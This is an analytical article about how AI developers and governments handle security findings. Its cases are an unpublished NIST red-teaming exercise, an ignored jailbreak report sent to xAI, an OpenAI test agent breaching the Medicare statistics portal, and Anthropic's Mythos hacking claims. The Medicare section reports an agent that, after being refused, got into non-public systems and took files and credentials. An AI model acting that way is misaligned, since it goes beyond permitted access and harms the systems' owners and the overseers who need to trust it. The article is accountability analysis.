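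The administration's AI action plan of July 2025 called for very similar exercises, so the administration wasn't against red teaming as such. But the plan also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from the framework, and an evaluation based on the old framework would have been awkward to publish or out of date. NIST has since published results from the CAISI contest on hijacking AI agents, a subject that has little to do with the disputed terms. This is consistent with the topic having been the obstacle, but one comparison is weak evidence.

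NIST's clearance records could settle much of this. If staff shelved the report before the inauguration on 20 January 2025, they were guessing what the new officials would want. If somebody stopped it afterwards, there should be a message that names that person and perhaps gives a reason.

### An automated reply from xAI

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address that xAI, now SpaceXAI, provides for reporting problems with its models. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the message included screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, one with step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, with the dangerous parts blacked out. He received only an automated reply. Ten months later he described the episode publicly, without explaining how the jailbreak worked.

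The wording is hard to blame here, since few subjects sound more alarming than a chemical weapon. Redacted screenshots are easy to doubt, but a reader who doubted them would normally write back and ask for more detail.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a fear of negligence claims, which may be part of the reason. Developers do think about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, and it withdrew its support only after a public backlash.

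But fear of lawsuits seems to explain confidentiality agreements better than it explains xAI's failure to answer the email. The email was already on xAI's server, and the automated reply shows when it arrived. A company that ignored a warning about chemical weapons would look worse in court than one that fixed the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic also face lawsuits, and they still pay people to report biological jailbreaks, on condition of secrecy.

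The simpler explanation is that the reporting channel was neglected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even at other developers, they have had to contact people they knew on the right team before anybody paid attention to a finding. They also cite the D- for risk assessment that SpaceXAI received in summer 2026 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers. A company that does little risk assessment probably has nobody assigned to read the reports it receives.

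xAI may still have read the emailed report and changed a filter without replying. Trying the same jailbreak again some weeks later would show whether the model's behaviour had changed, but not why. The company's log of who opened the email, and any ticket that followed, would show whether the report was read and whether it led to a change.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is the best documented of the four because the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November 2026, at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, sets out the sequence of events.

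OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked some of OpenAI's usual safeguards. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it couldn't find them, it got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The data it took included no individual patient records.

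| Step | Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 1 |
| They confirm that the flaw exists | 15 September | 4 |
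| The prime minister's office hears about it | 19 September | 4 |
| The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

More than half of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found out only because another incident in July, involving the AI platform Hugging Face, led it to search its old test runs. The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach either, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that it might never have come to light without the company's email.

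The next 29 days are harder to excuse. On 1 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, but they didn't discuss the breach, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Guardian Australia. Nine days later OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public and checks once a day.

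OpenAI's email to the agency opened by "notifying you of a security vulnerability" and recommended that it investigate. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* remarked on the sign-off, "Best". The larger problem was the word "vulnerability", because OpenAI's model had already used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file on the server, which made this an incident. The email included those facts, but further down.

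The agency's staff kept the word "vulnerability". On 14 September they were checking whether "the vulnerability is valid", and the agency's CISO told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". An email that began "our AI model broke into your server in June" would probably have reached the CISO's superiors faster. But staff would still have had to check the claim, and the message would have sat in the same inbox overnight, so better wording might have saved a few of the 97 days.

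OpenAI also got an important detail wrong in its email, writing that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's statement of 29 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might have seen no need to change its passwords.

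That error weakens OpenAI's main excuse. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. It still had this fact wrong after four weeks. Kwon conceded that it is better to tell people early with partial information, and OpenAI has since changed its practice. It told the New South Wales government about a later breach within 48 hours.

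KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* quotes his explanation for the choice of inbox, which was that "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That is believable, because security researchers usually send flaws to the security address, and the staff who wrote to Services Australia followed that habit. But the convention suits outsiders who have noticed a weakness in somebody else's system, not a company whose own software has exploited one and which can get a meeting with the deputy prime minister.

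#### Minor and unacceptable

On the day ministers announced the breach, Albanese called it "obviously unacceptable" and Marles said its impact was "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). In November, Albanese called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

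These judgements are compatible because "minor" describes what the agent took, mostly aggregate statistics and technical files, while "unacceptable" describes how it got them after the portal had refused its requests, and the delay in telling anyone. A headline with only one of the two words would leave readers with a very different impression.

A severity score would have been of limited help. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run commands on a server without an account scores 9.8 if the attacker can take full control. An analyst who counts only the limited reading and writing the agent did would score it 6.5. Albanese complained most about the 29 days and the general mailbox, which neither score measures.

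So timing and channel explain the anger better than the size of the harm does, though politics probably amplified it. Jose and Thomas (2026) point out in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia was already at odds with American technology companies over its ban on social media for under-16s. The government was also planning AI legislation, and the breach strengthened its case. In November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a duty for AI companies to report such incidents, but it had not released the full review.

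The influence of liability is harder to judge. OpenAI's legal team helped prepare the email and, according to HotNews.ro, the legal and security teams used AI for some of the wording, though people checked the text and sent it. Lawyers might well prefer "vulnerability" to "breach". But OpenAI had no legal duty to tell Australia anything, and a company mainly worried about being sued could have kept quiet. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Jose and Thomas, thinks governments should first try enforcing existing laws against unauthorised access.

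The tabled documents explain the Australian part of the delay fairly well, but there is no comparable record for OpenAI's 29 days. The company's internal messages from 12 August to 10 September would show whether Altman knew about the breach when he met Marles. Earlier drafts of the email would show whether someone wrote "incident" and someone else changed it.

### A leap in hacking ability

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that models had become good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this one showed "a leap in these cyber skills". The claim reached banks and governments within days. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access only to its partners in Project Glasswing.

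| Who responded | What they did |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, among others | Joined Project Glasswing to scan their own systems |
| German banks | Consulted authorities and security experts about the risks |
| UK AISI | Tested the model |
| Australia's Department of Home Affairs | Told agencies that they didn't need such models and should fix basic security first |

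The first two rows come from Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* and the last from iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Policy institutes also took the claim seriously. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) urges officials to treat the model as a national security risk needing urgent action. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* states as fact that Mythos found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so a reader who starts there might not realise that the claim came from the developer.

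Others suspected marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes someone who thought Mythos seemed overhyped, partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate it. The UK's AI Security Institute soon did, and found a step up over earlier models, most clearly in simulated attacks with many steps (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, thought the same evaluation left the matter open, because the institute couldn't tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who had helped make an explainer video about the model in its first days, later thought there was about an even chance that people had overstated its abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

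#### What Epoch AI found

The word "leap" covered two skills, discovery (finding a weakness in software) and exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research group, assessed them separately.

For exploit development, the reviewers combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was a real jump, about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. On trend, models as good as Mythos would have arrived around November anyway, so defenders got roughly seven months less to prepare than they might have expected.

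Many people had claimed that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this was often true of an early version of Mythos Preview that some testers had used, but not of the stronger version with the same name that went to Project Glasswing in April. Scores on several of the benchmarks were also near the maximum, so two models could score similarly even if one was much better.

The evidence on discovery was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and spending many times more on looking for flaws will uncover more of them with any decent model. The increase therefore can't show how much was due to Mythos.

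The best test of Mythos's ability to find flaws was curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people had already checked heavily, including with other AI tools. Mythos reported five problems in curl, of which one was a real flaw of low severity and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding issues than earlier tools. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

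Partners with access were more enthusiastic. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla rated Mythos as good as elite researchers but said it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter. This fits Anthropic's finding that experts mostly agreed with Mythos's severity ratings.

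#### Why people believed it

Anthropic's actions probably persuaded people more than the word "leap" did. It declined to sell its best model and gave away access worth up to $100 million, so it was worried, spending heavily on publicity, or both. The direct channel also mattered, because Glasswing's members could check the claim on their own code, while most sceptics couldn't.

The ambiguity seems to have done little harm to those who responded first. A bank should prepare for faster attacks if exploit development has jumped, even if discovery hasn't, and Home Affairs' advice to fix the basics was sound either way. The ambiguity mattered more to a company deciding whether to buy the model to find its own bugs, the use for which the evidence was weakest. Separate sentences on discovery and exploit development would have served that company better.

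To settle the question about discovery, somebody would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and the same budget, then count the confirmed flaws. Finding out whether the wording influenced the banks would require their internal papers from April, which would show whether they were responding to Anthropic's announcement, UK AISI's tests or newspaper coverage.

### The cases nobody hears about

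All four cases became public because somebody was unhappy or alarmed. Participants complained to WIRED, Barton-Cooper wrote an article, Albanese held a press conference, and Anthropic issued a public warning. When a developer fixes a reported problem within days, nobody has a reason to contact a journalist, so the case is less likely to become public.

The security firm Radware found that an OpenAI research agent could leak data from a user's Gmail account without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI told Radware that it had patched the flaw on 3 September 2025, and the news came out about two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable*. CyberScoop describes months of joint work in which OpenAI gave British government testers unreleased versions of its safeguards to check for weaknesses. OpenAI also says it has told more than 100 organisations about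 incidents involving its agents, and few of those cases have received nearly as much attention as Medicare's.

Press coverage can greatly exaggerate how often developers mishandle reports. As a hypothetical example, suppose developers receive 1,000 serious reports in a year and mishandle 20. If half of the mishandled reports reach the press but only 1% of the other 980 do, the public will hear about 10 failures and about 10 successes. Readers who relied on that coverage alone would conclude that developers mishandle half of all reports, when the true share is 2%.

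The public record can also leave out failures. Researchers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can't complain if a developer ignores them, and others give up after an automated reply. The US exercise would be missing too if no participant had spoken to a reporter. So the public cases can't show how often developers fail.

These cases are weak evidence about causes for the same reason. Medicare and xAI don't show that general inboxes cause findings to be neglected, because most of the reports that developers handle well may also arrive through general inboxes. Politics probably looks more important than it is, since journalists are more likely to cover a finding when a government is involved.

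To test any of these explanations, researchers would need a list of every report a developer received over some period, with each report's date, channel, opening lines and severity rating, and how long the developer took to reply and to fix the flaw. Developers already have most of this in their ticketing systems. Google's new archive will cover only a small part of it, the findings that earned large rewards, which are the least likely to have been ignored.
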